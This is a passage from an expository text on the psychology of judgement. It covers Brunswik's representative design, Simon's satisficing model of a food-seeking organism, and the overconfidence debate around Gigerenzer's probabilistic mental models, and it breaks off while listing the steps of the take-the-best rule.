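The other 42 Brunswikian studies used invented cases, and 33 of these combined the cues factorially. Only three preserved the natural combinations, one did neither, and five gave no information. A factorial set of roads would include some with many curves but no stretch where overtaking is forbidden. None of the 33 studies removed unrealistic cases like these. Researchers outside the tradition had not committed themselves to representative design, but they did slightly better, preserving the natural combinations in seven of their 56 studies with invented cases. Of the 74 Brunswikian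 studies, 53 did not measure achievement. This is unavoidable in some fields, such as criminal sentencing, where there is no record of the correct sentence, but such studies can't show how well a policy fits its environment.

Dhami and colleagues offer two explanations. Describing an environment's properties takes a lot of work. Regression also gives cleaner estimates of each cue's weight when the cues are uncorrelated, so the field's handbooks advised researchers to reduce the correlations. But without those correlations, people cannot substitute one cue for another as Brunswik thought they normally do. Hammond complained in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution* (1978) that others were reducing representative design to a cliché, yet he later admitted that he had not always used it himself because he feared that, like Brunswik, he "would become isolated and ostracized".

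### Nine comparisons of the two designs

If people judge natural and factorial cases by the same policy, testing them on factorial cases did little harm. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared the two kinds of case.

| Judgement | Factorial or similar cases | More representative cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment in a country (students) | 75 cases, two cues | 75 cases like those in training | 5 of 8 students had nonlinear policies with factorial cases, none with the others |
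| Bail | 18 judges, 8 cases each | 5 of the judges, 105 court cases | Three cues mattered on paper, one in court |
| Whether a car can cross safely | 20 students, 20 cases | 2,058 drivers turning left | Different weights and combinations |
| Breeding quality of pigs | 7 experts, 64 paper cases | The same experts, 8 photographs | 9 to 11 cues on paper, fewer than 3 from photographs |
| Criminal sentences | 72 paper cases | 800 court cases | More cues on paper, more interactions between cues in court |
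| Buying a car | 62 students, 18 cases | The same students, 18 adjusted cases | Two weights differed, but predictions were equally good |
| Police and teachers' pay | 19 arbitrators, 32 police disputes | The same arbitrators, 208 teacher disputes | No difference reported |
| Mental health problems | 28 general practitioners, 50 paper cases | 90 videotaped consultations | No difference reported |
| Look of shopping centres | 16 invented centres per person | 29 real centres | No difference reported |

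Six of the nine studies found a difference, but the pig judges show why counting studies is not enough. A cue counted as "used" if it was statistically significant, which depends on the number of cases as well as on the judge. A regression on eight pigs cannot give separate weights to nine cues, so the photographs could not have produced the same result as the paper cases even if the experts had judged both in the same way. Some cues also go together on real pigs, so a regression may credit one and drop the others although the expert looked at them all. The experts may have used fewer cues with the photographs, but these results don't establish that they did.

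The bail study changed several things at once. The paper cases and court cases came from different numbers of judges and were analysed with different statistical methods, and a courtroom contains information that a four-cue summary leaves out. The arbitrators decided police disputes on paper but teachers' disputes in real life. A finding of no difference can also be doubtful. The shopping-centre researchers reported none because the same cue carried the most weight in both conditions, yet four cues were significant for the invented centres and ten for the real ones, the opposite of the pattern in the pig and bail studies. Dhami and colleagues regard only the pig and car studies as rigorous, because these compared each person's policies under the two designs, and they draw no firm conclusion from the nine studies. They found stronger evidence that design matters in research on confidence and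 hindsight.

These studies also leave out accuracy, which the design can change even when the policy stays the same. Suppose the criterion is the sum of two equally variable cues and a person looks at only one of them. If the cues have a correlation of c, that person's achievement is √((1 + c)/2). In a factorial set, c is zero and achievement is 0.71. The cues to the attractiveness of the Colorado roads had an average correlation of 0.56, which would raise the same person's achievement to 0.88. A factorial test would therefore make a sensible shortcut look worse than it is on real roads.

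More recently, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, compared two ways of presenting the same cases. They asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students which emergency patients were in danger of acute deterioration. The cases came from hospital records, which showed who had later died, needed resuscitation or gone into intensive care. Every participant judged 25 cases on paper and, about a week later, the same cases on a computerised manikin with breathing sounds and a bedside monitor. Both versions kept the natural combinations of symptoms, so the experiment tests the effect of realistic presentation, not of factorial design.

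The more realistic version produced slightly worse judgements. Average achievement was 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the manikin. G fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a difference on the border of statistical significance, while consistency hardly changed. Paper always came first, so any practice effect should have favoured the manikin. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) found that participants weighted the cues similarly in both versions. They relied too much on temperature and too little on breathing rate and level of consciousness. The clearest exception was heart rate, which they overweighted on paper but not with the manikin.

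Older comparisons of paper cases with medical practice disagree. Nine rheumatologists gave similar ratings to real patients and, some weeks later, to written descriptions of them. In other studies, general practitioners' answers to written cases did not predict how often they referred patients to specialists, and physicians ordered fewer tests in practice than on paper. Yang and colleagues did not observe the nurses at work, and a manikin cannot turn pale or answer a question, so it is unknown which of the two scores is closer to the nurses' accuracy on a ward.

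## Simon's model of a food-seeking organism

Herbert Simon invented an environment to study, while Brunswik and Hammond tried to describe real ones, which took a lot of work. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, a 1956 paper for psychologists, he asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be if it only had to stay alive. Economists of the time assumed that a decision-maker had nearly complete knowledge, a consistent ranking of every outcome and great skill in calculation. Simon thought that no living creature had these powers and that many environments did not require them.

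Simon's organism has a single need, food. Most of its world is bare, but it contains scattered heaps of food, each big enough for a meal. The organism wanders at random until it sees a heap, goes straight to it and eats, and then rests if it has time to spare. It has no map, and it never compares one heap with another.

To work out its chances, Simon treated its world as a maze of branching paths and defined four quantities:

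- p is the share of branching points that have food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each point.
- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

The organism sees d points at a distance of one move, d² at two moves, and d^v at the limit of its vision. Each move carries that limit one step further and brings d^v new points into view. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power d^v. Walking to food at the limit of vision takes v moves, so the organism starves unless it sees some within its first H − v moves. Because the food lies at random, the chances for successive moves multiply:

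probability of starving = (1 − p)^((H − v)·d^v).

The formula ignores the points already in view when the search begins, which matter little if food is rare.

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves in which to search. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, so the chance of seeing food on any one move is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%. The chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000. (Simon gave one in 10,000.) A blind organism, which could find food only by landing on it, would visit 100 points in the same time and starve 99 times out of 100. With a third more time to search, the sighted organism's risk falls to about one in 600,000. If it sees four moves ahead instead of three, the risk is practically zero. Over 1,000 meals, the organism in the main example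 has a 4% chance of starving at some point.

Such limited vision helps this much only because of the maze's structure. If the organism instead lived on open ground divided into squares and saw three squares in every direction, it would see a block seven squares wide, and each step in a straight line would reveal only seven new squares. After 100 steps it would have seen 700 new squares, and it would starve with a probability of 0.9999^700, or 93%, even though it could see as far and store as much food as before. A later computer version of the model, *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, uses a grid of this kind. In that version, vision and moving in a fairly direct line both matter when food is rare. An organism that keeps turning back searches the same ground again, which cannot happen in a maze whose paths never rejoin.

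### Hugo's castle

In *Bounded Rationality, Shared Experiences, and Social Relationships in Herbert A. Simon's Perspective*, Fiori (2016) reports that Simon regarded 1955 and 1956 as his most important years as a scientist. Simon was so pleased with the 1956 paper that a year later he turned it into a short story, "The Apple", which he included in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. In the story, a man named Hugo lives alone in a windowless castle. Each room has four or five glass exit doors, which lock behind him, and through them he can see five or six rooms ahead. A few rooms contain a table laid with food. Simon remarks that with better mathematics Hugo could have estimated how many.

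Hugo takes about ten minutes to cross a room and usually sees a table within an hour or two, say after nine rooms. His chance of seeing one is therefore about 1/9 each time he crosses a room. Each room has four doors and he can see five rooms ahead, so each move reveals 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms. Roughly one room in 9,000 must therefore have a table.

But the castle does not quite match the model. If the tables stood at random, one search in 17 would last four hours or more, and Hugo, who eats twice a day, would have such a search about every nine days. In the story he has had only one. His meals must be spread more evenly than they would be at random, so he is safer than the organism in the paper.

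Food that lies in clumps has the opposite effect. If the same amount of food in Simon's main example came in groups of ten heaps that all came into view together, the organism would find one group on average in 100 moves, instead of ten separate heaps. Its chance of starving would rise from one in 22,000 to about 37%. Searching near the last meal would help in such a world, but it is useless when food lies at random. Simon's organism can do without memory or strategy partly because its environment has no pattern to exploit. He chose the numbers for illustration and did not measure any animal's surroundings, so the model shows that a very simple rule can be enough, but not how often it is.

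### Several needs without a utility function

An organism that needs both water and food seems to face a harder problem than one that needs only food, because time spent looking for one can't be spent looking for the other. Economists would describe its choices with a utility function, a common scale on which more of one good can make up for less of another. Simon showed that the organism doesn't need a utility function if it can store enough food and water.

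Let M be the average number of moves that it takes to see food. This is one divided by the chance of seeing food on a single move, or about 10.5 in the example. Suppose that the organism can store enough food for μ moves on top of the H moves that it keeps in reserve for a safe search. It can then ignore food until μ moves after its last meal. Leaving aside the short walk to the heap, the share of its time that it spends searching is

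λ = M / (M + μ).

With a μ of 95, λ is 10%, which leaves 90% free for water, sleep or a mate. Each need has its own store and threshold. When its water store falls to the threshold, the organism looks for water, and it never has to work out how much water a meal is worth. If two needs become pressing at once, it must rank them, but a simple ranking is enough while the reserves are large.

Miłkowski (2016) points out in *Models of Environment* that Simon acknowledged the likeness between his organism and Grey Walter's robots. Walter, a neurophysiologist, had built small wheeled machines that steered towards light and returned to their hutch to recharge.

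An economist can still write down a function that the organism maximises, for example one that equals 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies. Simon granted in 1959 that one can translate the search for a satisfactory return into maximising utility, but denied that the translation has any operational meaning. The organism does not calculate the function, and the function does not help predict what the organism will do next. This is a good reply as long as the organism has time to meet all its needs. If food and water become so scarce that meeting every need would take more time than it has, the organism must neglect something, and we again have to ask how much each need is worth.

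The scheme also works only for needs that an organism can store reserves for, which excludes escaping from predators. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) considered an organism that has many needs, can attend to only one thing at a time, and lives among unpredictable threats and opportunities. He gave it two mechanisms. One ends the pursuit of a goal so that no single goal takes up all the organism's attention. The other interrupts whatever the organism is doing when something urgent happens, and has the properties usually attributed to emotion.

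### Satisficing

In the 1956 paper, Simon used the word "satisfice" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The idea is already present, without the word, in Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which he wrote for economists. (The term "bounded rationality" came later still, in 1957, by the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.)

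The 1955 paper replaces the full ranking of outcomes with a division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as acceptable. This threshold is his *aspiration level*, and if offers arrive one at a time, he takes the first that reaches it. He may accept $16,000 even though he would prefer $25,000, because he has to answer the first offer before he knows whether the second will come.

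A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best price to hold out for. Simon proved in an appendix that on any day this price equals the amount the seller can expect to get if he refuses that day's offer and chooses optimally afterward. Suppose that there are three days, with one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that the seller must take the last offer. He can expect $15,000 on the last day, so on the second day he should accept $15,000 or more. If he reaches the second day, he can therefore expect $16,250, so he should accept no less than that on the first. By following this policy from the start, he can expect to get $16,953.

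A seller who simply sticks to $15,000 on the first two days can expect $16,875, a loss of only $78. If he sticks to $19,000, he can expect $15,855, and loses about $1,100. "Good enough" is thus nearly as good as the best when the aspiration level suits the market, and a good deal worse when it doesn't. Simon recognised the condition, and said that satisficing can stand in for optimising provided one can set the level "reasonably". He suggested that the seller start high, watch the offers that come in and adjust. As a general principle, he proposed that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which in the long run tends to make sure that a satisfactory option exists. A persistent decider may look for further options instead of lowering the level. (Later researchers tried out rules of this kind on the search for a mate.)

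Hugo's story shows the danger of rising aspirations. One day he turns away from a table with rye bread because he has begun to think of French bread. Many tables in the story have French bread, so he only has to search longer. If only one table in ten had it, he would have to walk through about 85 rooms to see one, which would take about 14 hours.

Aspiration levels also work for goals that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all four. Chess players simplify in a similar way when they look for a good move rather than the best one. Simon estimated that 16 moves allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions where he looked only for clearly winning lines, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

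Simon's evidence that people in general choose like this was slight. He called it "casual empiricism", and his firmest claim was that nobody had shown that people carry out the calculations of the classical theory in complicated situations. He did little to add to this evidence later. Bendor (2024), in *Intelligence versus rationality*, finds that Simon rarely studied satisficing once he became a cognitive scientist, and that from the 1960s he often worked on how experts plan.

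### The ant on the beach

Simon returned to the environment in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969; third edition 1996). Its chapter *The Psychology of Thinking* begins with an ant walking home across a beach, turning aside to ease its climb up a small dune and going around a pebble. Simon draws the path on paper and shows it to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or a sailing boat beating upwind. Simon explains that the path is complicated because the beach is complicated, and that the ant itself is simple.

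He proposed that the same is true of people when they think. One of his examples is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5.

In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D is 5, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, but a solver need try hardly any of them. Two fives make ten, so T is 0. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be 9 with one carried in, because 0 is taken. A plus A, plus a carried one, must then end in 9, so A is 4. We learn a lot about the puzzle from a transcript of someone reasoning this way, but in Simon's view we learn only a few general limits of the person, such as how little we can hold in short-term memory.

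The obvious objection is that people know a great deal, and that a chess master's mind is far from simple. Simon answered by counting the contents of memory as part of the environment in which thinking takes place. This protects the hypothesis, but if everything complicated inside the head belongs to the environment, what remains is simple almost by definition. Simon had already moved the boundary in the 1955 paper, where he wrote that what we call the environment may lie partly "within the skin of the biological organism" and gave limits on computing power as an example.

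### The two blades

Simon's best-known statement on the subject is in *Invariants of Human Behavior* (1990), where he compared rational behaviour to the cutting of a pair of scissors. One blade stands for the environment in which a person has to solve a problem, and the other for the person's own powers of computation. The economist Alfred Marshall had used the same image for supply and demand a century earlier, to argue that it is pointless to ask which blade does the cutting.

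The 1956 formula illustrates the metaphor. Two of its quantities, p and d, describe the environment, while v and H describe the organism. Knowing only that the organism sees three moves ahead is not enough to predict whether it will live, since it thrives in the maze and dies on the grid.

Enrico Petracca, a historian of economic thought, argues that Simon did not use the metaphor consistently. Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's work. In the adaptive version, for which Simon is famous, mind and environment fit each other. Another version is driven by cognition, and the third by the environment. In the KLI's *New Publication* (2024), an announcement by an Austrian research institute of which he is a fellow, Petracca traces this to Simon's habit of dividing the world into nearly independent modules. Readers could then study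 one blade more or less by itself, and two traditions grew up that both claim Simon as their founder. The best-known candidates are the heuristics-and-biases programme, which concentrated on the mind, and Gigerenzer's, which stresses the environment. (The economist Vernon Smith uses "ecological rationality" differently, for order that emerges in markets and customs without a designer.)

The two founding papers partly support Petracca. Simon announced in 1955 that he would begin with the organism and leave the environment to a sequel, and he published the first part for economists and the second for psychologists. An economist who read only the first could easily conclude that bounded rationality is about human limits. Simon's example of the ant emphasises the environment instead, as does a 1996 letter in which he compared economic actors to electrons, whose behaviour depends on the fields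 around them. But Simon could divide the subject between papers without changing his theory. Even in the 1955 paper, he defines his task as finding a kind of rationality that suits both the powers of organisms and the environments in which they live. Petracca's case is therefore stronger as an explanation of how others read Simon than as evidence that Simon held three different views.

### Whether Simon drew on Brunswik

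Brunswik and Simon both located half of the explanation of behaviour outside the person, within a few years of each other, but Simon's founding papers give no sign that one learned from the other. The footnotes of the 1955 paper cite economists and statisticians such as Kenneth Arrow, Franco Modigliani and Abraham Wald, but never Brunswik, and the 1956 paper's reference list does not include him either. The two men could have met, since Simon worked at Berkeley from 1939 to 1942, when Brunswik was teaching there. Simon also drew on the work of Edward Tolman, who had brought Brunswik to California, in his first book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), so an indirect influence is possible.

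Brunswik's perceiver has to infer size or distance from cues that are often misleading, whereas Simon's organism sees food without error up to a fixed distance and nothing beyond it, so it never has to judge how far to trust a cue. Brunswik also measured accuracy, while Simon asked only whether the organism gets enough food.

Later authors combined Simon's ideas with Brunswik's. Gigerenzer and Goldstein took the cues and the reference class for their study of German cities from Brunswik. They took from Simon the idea of stopping a search once one has enough to decide. Gigerenzer (2024), in *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality*, credits Simon with the principle that one should study how minds adapt to environments and not model either alone. Gigerenzer had started from Brunswik's work. In 1991 he and two colleagues published what they called a Brunswikian theory of how confident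 people are in their answers to questions such as which of two cities is larger.

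## Confidence in answers about city sizes

People who say they are 100% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right only about 80% of the time. When they say 90%, they are right about 75% of the time. Psychologists measure this with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. Participants choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 50%, a guess, to 100%. The researchers then count the correct answers at each confidence level. They also subtract the percentage correct on the whole test from the average confidence, and call a positive difference *overconfidence*.

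By the 1980s, psychologists considered overconfidence one of their most reliable findings. Warning people about it or paying them for good performance hardly reduced it. A popular explanation was that people search their memory only for reasons that support the answer they have chosen. But when Asher Koriat and two colleagues asked participants in 1980 to write down a reason against their answer, overconfidence fell by only about two percentage points, and a similar experiment in 1982 found no effect. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that overconfidence resulted from how researchers chose their questions.

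### How a cue becomes a level of confidence

Their theory describes how someone answers a question quickly. Suppose someone is asked in 1989, when Bonn was the capital of West Germany, whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. They first try to answer from memory. If they remember that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, they choose Bonn with 100% confidence. Memory is sometimes wrong, so some of these certain answers are wrong too.

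If memory supplies no answer, the person treats the two cities as members of a reference class, such as all German cities, and looks for a cue that separates them. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the reference class, together with its cues and their validities, a *probabilistic mental model*. The person tries the cues in order of validity. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, having a team in the top soccer league had a validity of 0.91, but neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had such a team. The person may then check whether only one city is a state capital, has a shorter licence-plate code, or is unfamiliar, but none of these cues separates Heidelberg and Bonn. The person then recalls that Bonn is the national capital and stops searching.

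The person chooses Bonn and reports the validity of the capital cue as their confidence. If experience suggests that the capital is the larger city in 70% of such pairs, the person says 70%. Both the choice and the confidence come from this single cue, even if other cues would favour Heidelberg. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and says 50%.

The theory assumes that people have learned the validities fairly accurately, at least on average. Gigerenzer and colleagues admitted that this was bold. They supported it with evidence that people register how often things happen with very little effort, but the real test was whether confidence would match accuracy on a fair sample of questions.

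### What tricky questions do to a good judge

Dhami and colleagues describe a person who knows only one cue to the size of American cities: whether a city has one of the world's 50 busiest airports. Among the 50 largest cities, this cue has a validity of 0.6, meaning that in about 60 of 100 randomly drawn pairs where only one city has such an airport, that city is larger. The person always chooses the city with the airport, reports 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time.

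Now suppose an experimenter wants an interesting quiz and prefers pairs such as Atlanta and Baltimore, where Atlanta has the airport but Baltimore was the larger city. If the quiz has 30 pairs of this kind and 30 in which the cue gives the right answer, the person will still report 60% confidence but get only half of the answers right, and so will appear overconfident by ten points. With 15 misleading pairs and 45 ordinary ones, the person will be right 75% of the time and appear underconfident by 15 points, even though their knowledge is the same in all three tests.

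Real quizzes contain many questions that mislead most people. Almost everyone answers incorrectly when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, but nobody would bother to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. In a 1977 study, only 4.8% of participants knew that three quarters of the world's cacao came from Africa and not from South America. Gigerenzer and colleagues found no study of confidence in general knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined reference class.

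### The experiments in Konstanz

The theory also predicts that people's confidence in single answers will differ from their estimate of how many answers they got right. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this with two wine tasters. One offers the other a bottle from his cellar if the other can guess where the grapes grew. The guesser knows the relevant cues and is fairly confident about each bottle. But he also knows that his friend likes to pick untypical wines, so he expects to be right less often over many bottles than his confidence in each would suggest. Similarly, someone judging a pair of cities thinks of cities, while someone estimating how many of the last 50 questions they got right thinks of earlier quizzes, which were usually tricky. On tricky questions, people should be overconfident in single answers but estimate their total accurately, whereas on randomly drawn questions their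 confidence should be accurate and their estimated total too low.

To test this, the researchers randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs as questions. They added 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and after every 50 questions estimated how many they had got right.

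| | General-knowledge questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Estimated number correct out of 50 | about 25 | about 27 |
| True number correct out of 50 | about 26 | about 36 |

All the predictions were correct. The same students were overconfident by almost 14 points on one set of questions, while their confidence was accurate to within a point on the other. Informing half of them about overconfidence made no difference to their ratings. The estimated totals are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because they barely changed between the two sets although the true totals differed by almost ten. The theory implies this if the students thought of earlier quizzes both times, but a habit of answering "about half" would produce the same numbers.

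The researchers repeated the experiment with 97 other students and a new sample of 21 cities. This time they explicitly told the students that, for example, 80% of the answers they rated at 80% should be correct. Overconfidence was 15.4 points on the general-knowledge questions and 2.8 on the city questions. The students estimated that they had answered 52% of the general-knowledge questions and 63.5% of the city questions correctly, but their true scores were 56.2% and 75.3%. They had noticed that the city questions were easier but underestimated the difference.

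This second experiment also tested whether people simply use the two scales differently. Some students estimated their number of correct answers after every two questions instead of every 50. The gap between confidence and estimated accuracy shrank by about 12 points, presumably because they could still remember how sure they had been. If the gap came only from using the scales differently, it should not depend on the length of the series.

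Gigerenzer (1991) goes further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, denying that a gap between confidence and accuracy violates probability theory. Statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency do not assign probabilities to single answers, and those who define it as a degree of belief require only that a person's beliefs be consistent. He is right, but this is an odd defence for a theory that counts the close match between confidence and accuracy on city questions as a success. If confidence is supposed to match accuracy there, a mismatch elsewhere is a failure by the same standard.

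The students' own explanations also point to a real shortcoming. Sixty-seven of the 97 estimated that some of their "100% sure" answers were wrong. Most of them explained that they had been certain each time, but knew that some answers would be wrong and did not know which. They had good information about how tricky quizzes are, but did not use it to lower their confidence in any single answer.

### Hindsight

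The choice of questions may also exaggerate *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to believe, once they know the answer, that they would have known it all along. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated it in 1975 with predictions about President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow. After the visits, students overestimated how confident they had been about the events they thought had happened.

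In 1997 the psychologist Anders Winman told participants the answers to questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, and asked which answer they would have chosen without this help. Dhami and colleagues report that he found hindsight bias on 42% of the questions when he used a selected set and 29% when he drew the countries at random. On the selected questions, 14 of 20 participants did better in hindsight than without help, but only 3 of 20 did on the random ones. In a larger experiment with up to 300 questions per person, the bias disappeared when the same people answered before and after learning the facts.

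The 29% need not mean that some bias remained, since chance alone will make people look better in hindsight on some questions. But the comparison has another weakness, because knowing the answer can improve a person's choice only if they would otherwise have chosen wrongly, which happens more often with tricky questions. Easy questions therefore give hindsight bias fewer opportunities to appear, even if people are just as prone to it.

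### Tricky or merely difficult

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made a similar objection to the Konstanz experiments in 1992, pointing out that the city questions were much easier than the general-knowledge questions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had shown in 1977 that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, with the switch occurring at about 75% correct. This *hard-easy effect* could by itself explain why overconfidence was large on the general-knowledge questions, where people got 53% right, and vanished on the city questions, where they got 72% right.

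Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to rule out another explanation, that people are better judges of their knowledge of cities. They picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions and found the same overconfidence on both, so the subject matter was not the reason. But this doesn't answer Griffin and Tversky, because picking the hardest city questions makes the set both more difficult and less representative.

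Griffin and Tversky also drew pairs of American states and asked which had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. Participants were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky used such results in 1996, during a wider dispute with Gigerenzer over standards of rationality, to argue that overconfidence also occurs in representative samples.

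Griffin and Tversky's own explanation is that people respond too much to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight, so they are overconfident when the evidence is striking but unreliable, and underconfident when it is modest but solid. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a summary of this work, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the letter's warmth is the strength of the evidence and the writer's credibility is its weight. In one study, participants predicted their own moves and those of someone they had only briefly met in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each of two players decides whether to cooperate. They were clearly overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. A biased choice of questions is unlikely to explain that result.

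The results on the states are weaker evidence against Gigerenzer and colleagues, who had claimed that confidence is accurate only in environments that people know. Most people have never had reason to learn which states have higher turnout. This defence is reasonable, but it would excuse any failure of the theory unless researchers could measure familiarity separately. It also does not make the participants' confidence accurate, because a person who is right half the time and claims to be 60% sure is overconfident whether or not the subject is familiar.

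In 1987 David Ronis and Frank Yates found that people got more general-knowledge questions right than predictions of basketball games, yet were more overconfident about the questions. This is hard to explain by difficulty alone, because the hard-easy effect implies more overconfidence on the harder task. Gigerenzer and colleagues explained the result by arguing that researchers can select tricky questions but can't select tricky games before they are played.

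By 2000 there were enough studies to compare fair and selected samples directly. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected 130 data sets on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They classed 35 of the samples as representative, meaning that the original researchers had defined a reference class and drawn questions from it at random.

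| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average size of the error in either direction | 10 points | 3 points |

Average confidence was the same in both groups, and only accuracy differed. This is what one would expect if people base their confidence on cues that work in the world and are then asked questions on which those cues fail. To answer Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues also compared hard samples of equal difficulty, averaging 65% correct in each group. Overconfidence was 10 points in the 29 selected samples and 5 points in the 12 representative ones. The choice of questions therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but representative sampling does not eliminate it for hard questions. Seventeen of the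 35 representative samples came from the researchers' own laboratory, although the results from elsewhere were similar.

### What random error can produce

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that people can look overconfident merely because they put numbers on their feelings imprecisely. Suppose a woman feels 100% sure about 50 answers and gets them all right, and feels 80% sure about another 50 and gets 40 right. Her feelings are accurate, but one time in five she carelessly writes down the wrong one of the two numbers.

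Fifty answers then have a rating of 100%. Forty of them belong there and are all correct. The other ten should have been rated 80%, and eight of those are correct. She is thus right on 48 of the 50 answers she rated at 100%, or 96%, and looks overconfident. However, she looks underconfident if we start with the 50 answers she really felt certain about, because she got all of them right but gave them an average rating of 96%. Her average confidence and her score on the whole test are both 90%.

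Random error can therefore explain part of the best-known finding, that people are wrong on many of the answers they claim to be certain about. It probably explains why the Konstanz students were right on only 90.8% of the city questions they rated at 100%, even though their average confidence was accurate. Harvey (1997) objected that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists originally set out to explain. The objection has some force, since the woman in the example is not overconfident on average.

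But the error can also affect average confidence, because the scale stops at 50% and 100%. On a test about which someone knows nothing, every rating should be 50%, so any error raises her average confidence. On a test where she is certain of every answer, any error lowers it. This produces overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones, known as the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues estimated from their data that this would produce about 6 percentage points of overconfidence when people get half of the answers right, and about 6 points of underconfidence when they get them all right.

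The hard-easy effect has a second statistical source. Let c be the proportion of correct answers on a test and x the average confidence, so that overconfidence is x − c. Any luck that raises c lowers x − c by the same amount. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out the consequences. Across many tests, the covariance between the proportion of correct answers and overconfidence is

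cov(c, x − c) = cov(c, x) − var(c).

Overconfidence falls as the proportion correct rises, which is the hard-easy effect, whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than the proportion correct does. It nearly always does, because an answer counts as either 0 or 1, while confidence stays between 0.5 and 1. Even someone who in the long run is right on exactly 70% of the answers she rates at 70% will be unlucky on some tests and appear overconfident on those. Merkle concludes that almost every judge, however good or bad, will show the effect, so it is not evidence for any particular theory of confidence.

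This weakens Griffin and Tversky's case that the hard-easy effect reveals how people weigh evidence, but it does not remove their objection to the Konstanz experiments. Even if statistics alone make people look overconfident on hard tests, comparing a hard test with an easy one is still unfair. The comparison at equal difficulty answers their objection better than any proof that the effect is an artefact.

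Random error does not replace the explanation based on tricky questions. People's ratings would presumably contain as much random error on a selected set of questions as on a random one, but accuracy was 8 points lower on the selected sets. Jack Soll studied both random error and the structure of the environment in 1996 and treated them as joint causes.

### Overconfidence that remains in fair samples

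Juslin and colleagues tried to remove both statistical effects from their own 17 representative data sets. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional point of accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 0.20 points, which was not significantly different from zero. On a test where people got half of the answers right, they would be overconfident by about 3 points. The researchers warned that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined, and the margin of error included a fall of nearly 0.5 points. The hard-easy effect is therefore smaller than it had seemed, but it may still exist.

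Fair sampling therefore removes most of the overconfidence on two-choice questions about familiar subjects. About 5 points remain on hard samples, and careless ratings might explain two or three of them. A general tendency to search for supporting reasons or to think well of oneself would then explain little of the overconfidence, at least on this kind of question.

Juslin and colleagues report more overconfidence when people give a range than when they choose between two answers. For a range, someone might be asked for lower and upper limits that they are 80% sure contain the population of Hamburg. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the way random error affects ranges, and a modest part to people staying too close to their first guess. Moore and Healy separate three things that psychologists had called overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating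 oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They find that the third is the most persistent.

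## Take-the-best against multiple regression

The 1991 theory of confidence includes a rule for choosing between two options by the best cue that separates them, ignoring the other cues. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Goldstein took this rule out of the theory, named it "Take The Best" and asked how often it gives the right answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, recall that the group expected it to be slightly less accurate than multiple regression because it was simpler. When the group asked experienced decision theorists to guess the difference, they usually said 5 to 10 percentage points, and nobody guessed that take-the-best would be more accurate.

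### The rule and its rivals

A person who uses take-the-best to decide which of two cities is larger follows three steps:

1. Take the most valid cue not yet tried, and recall whether each city has the feature.
2. If one city has it and the other doesn't, or the person doesn't know whether the other has it, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.
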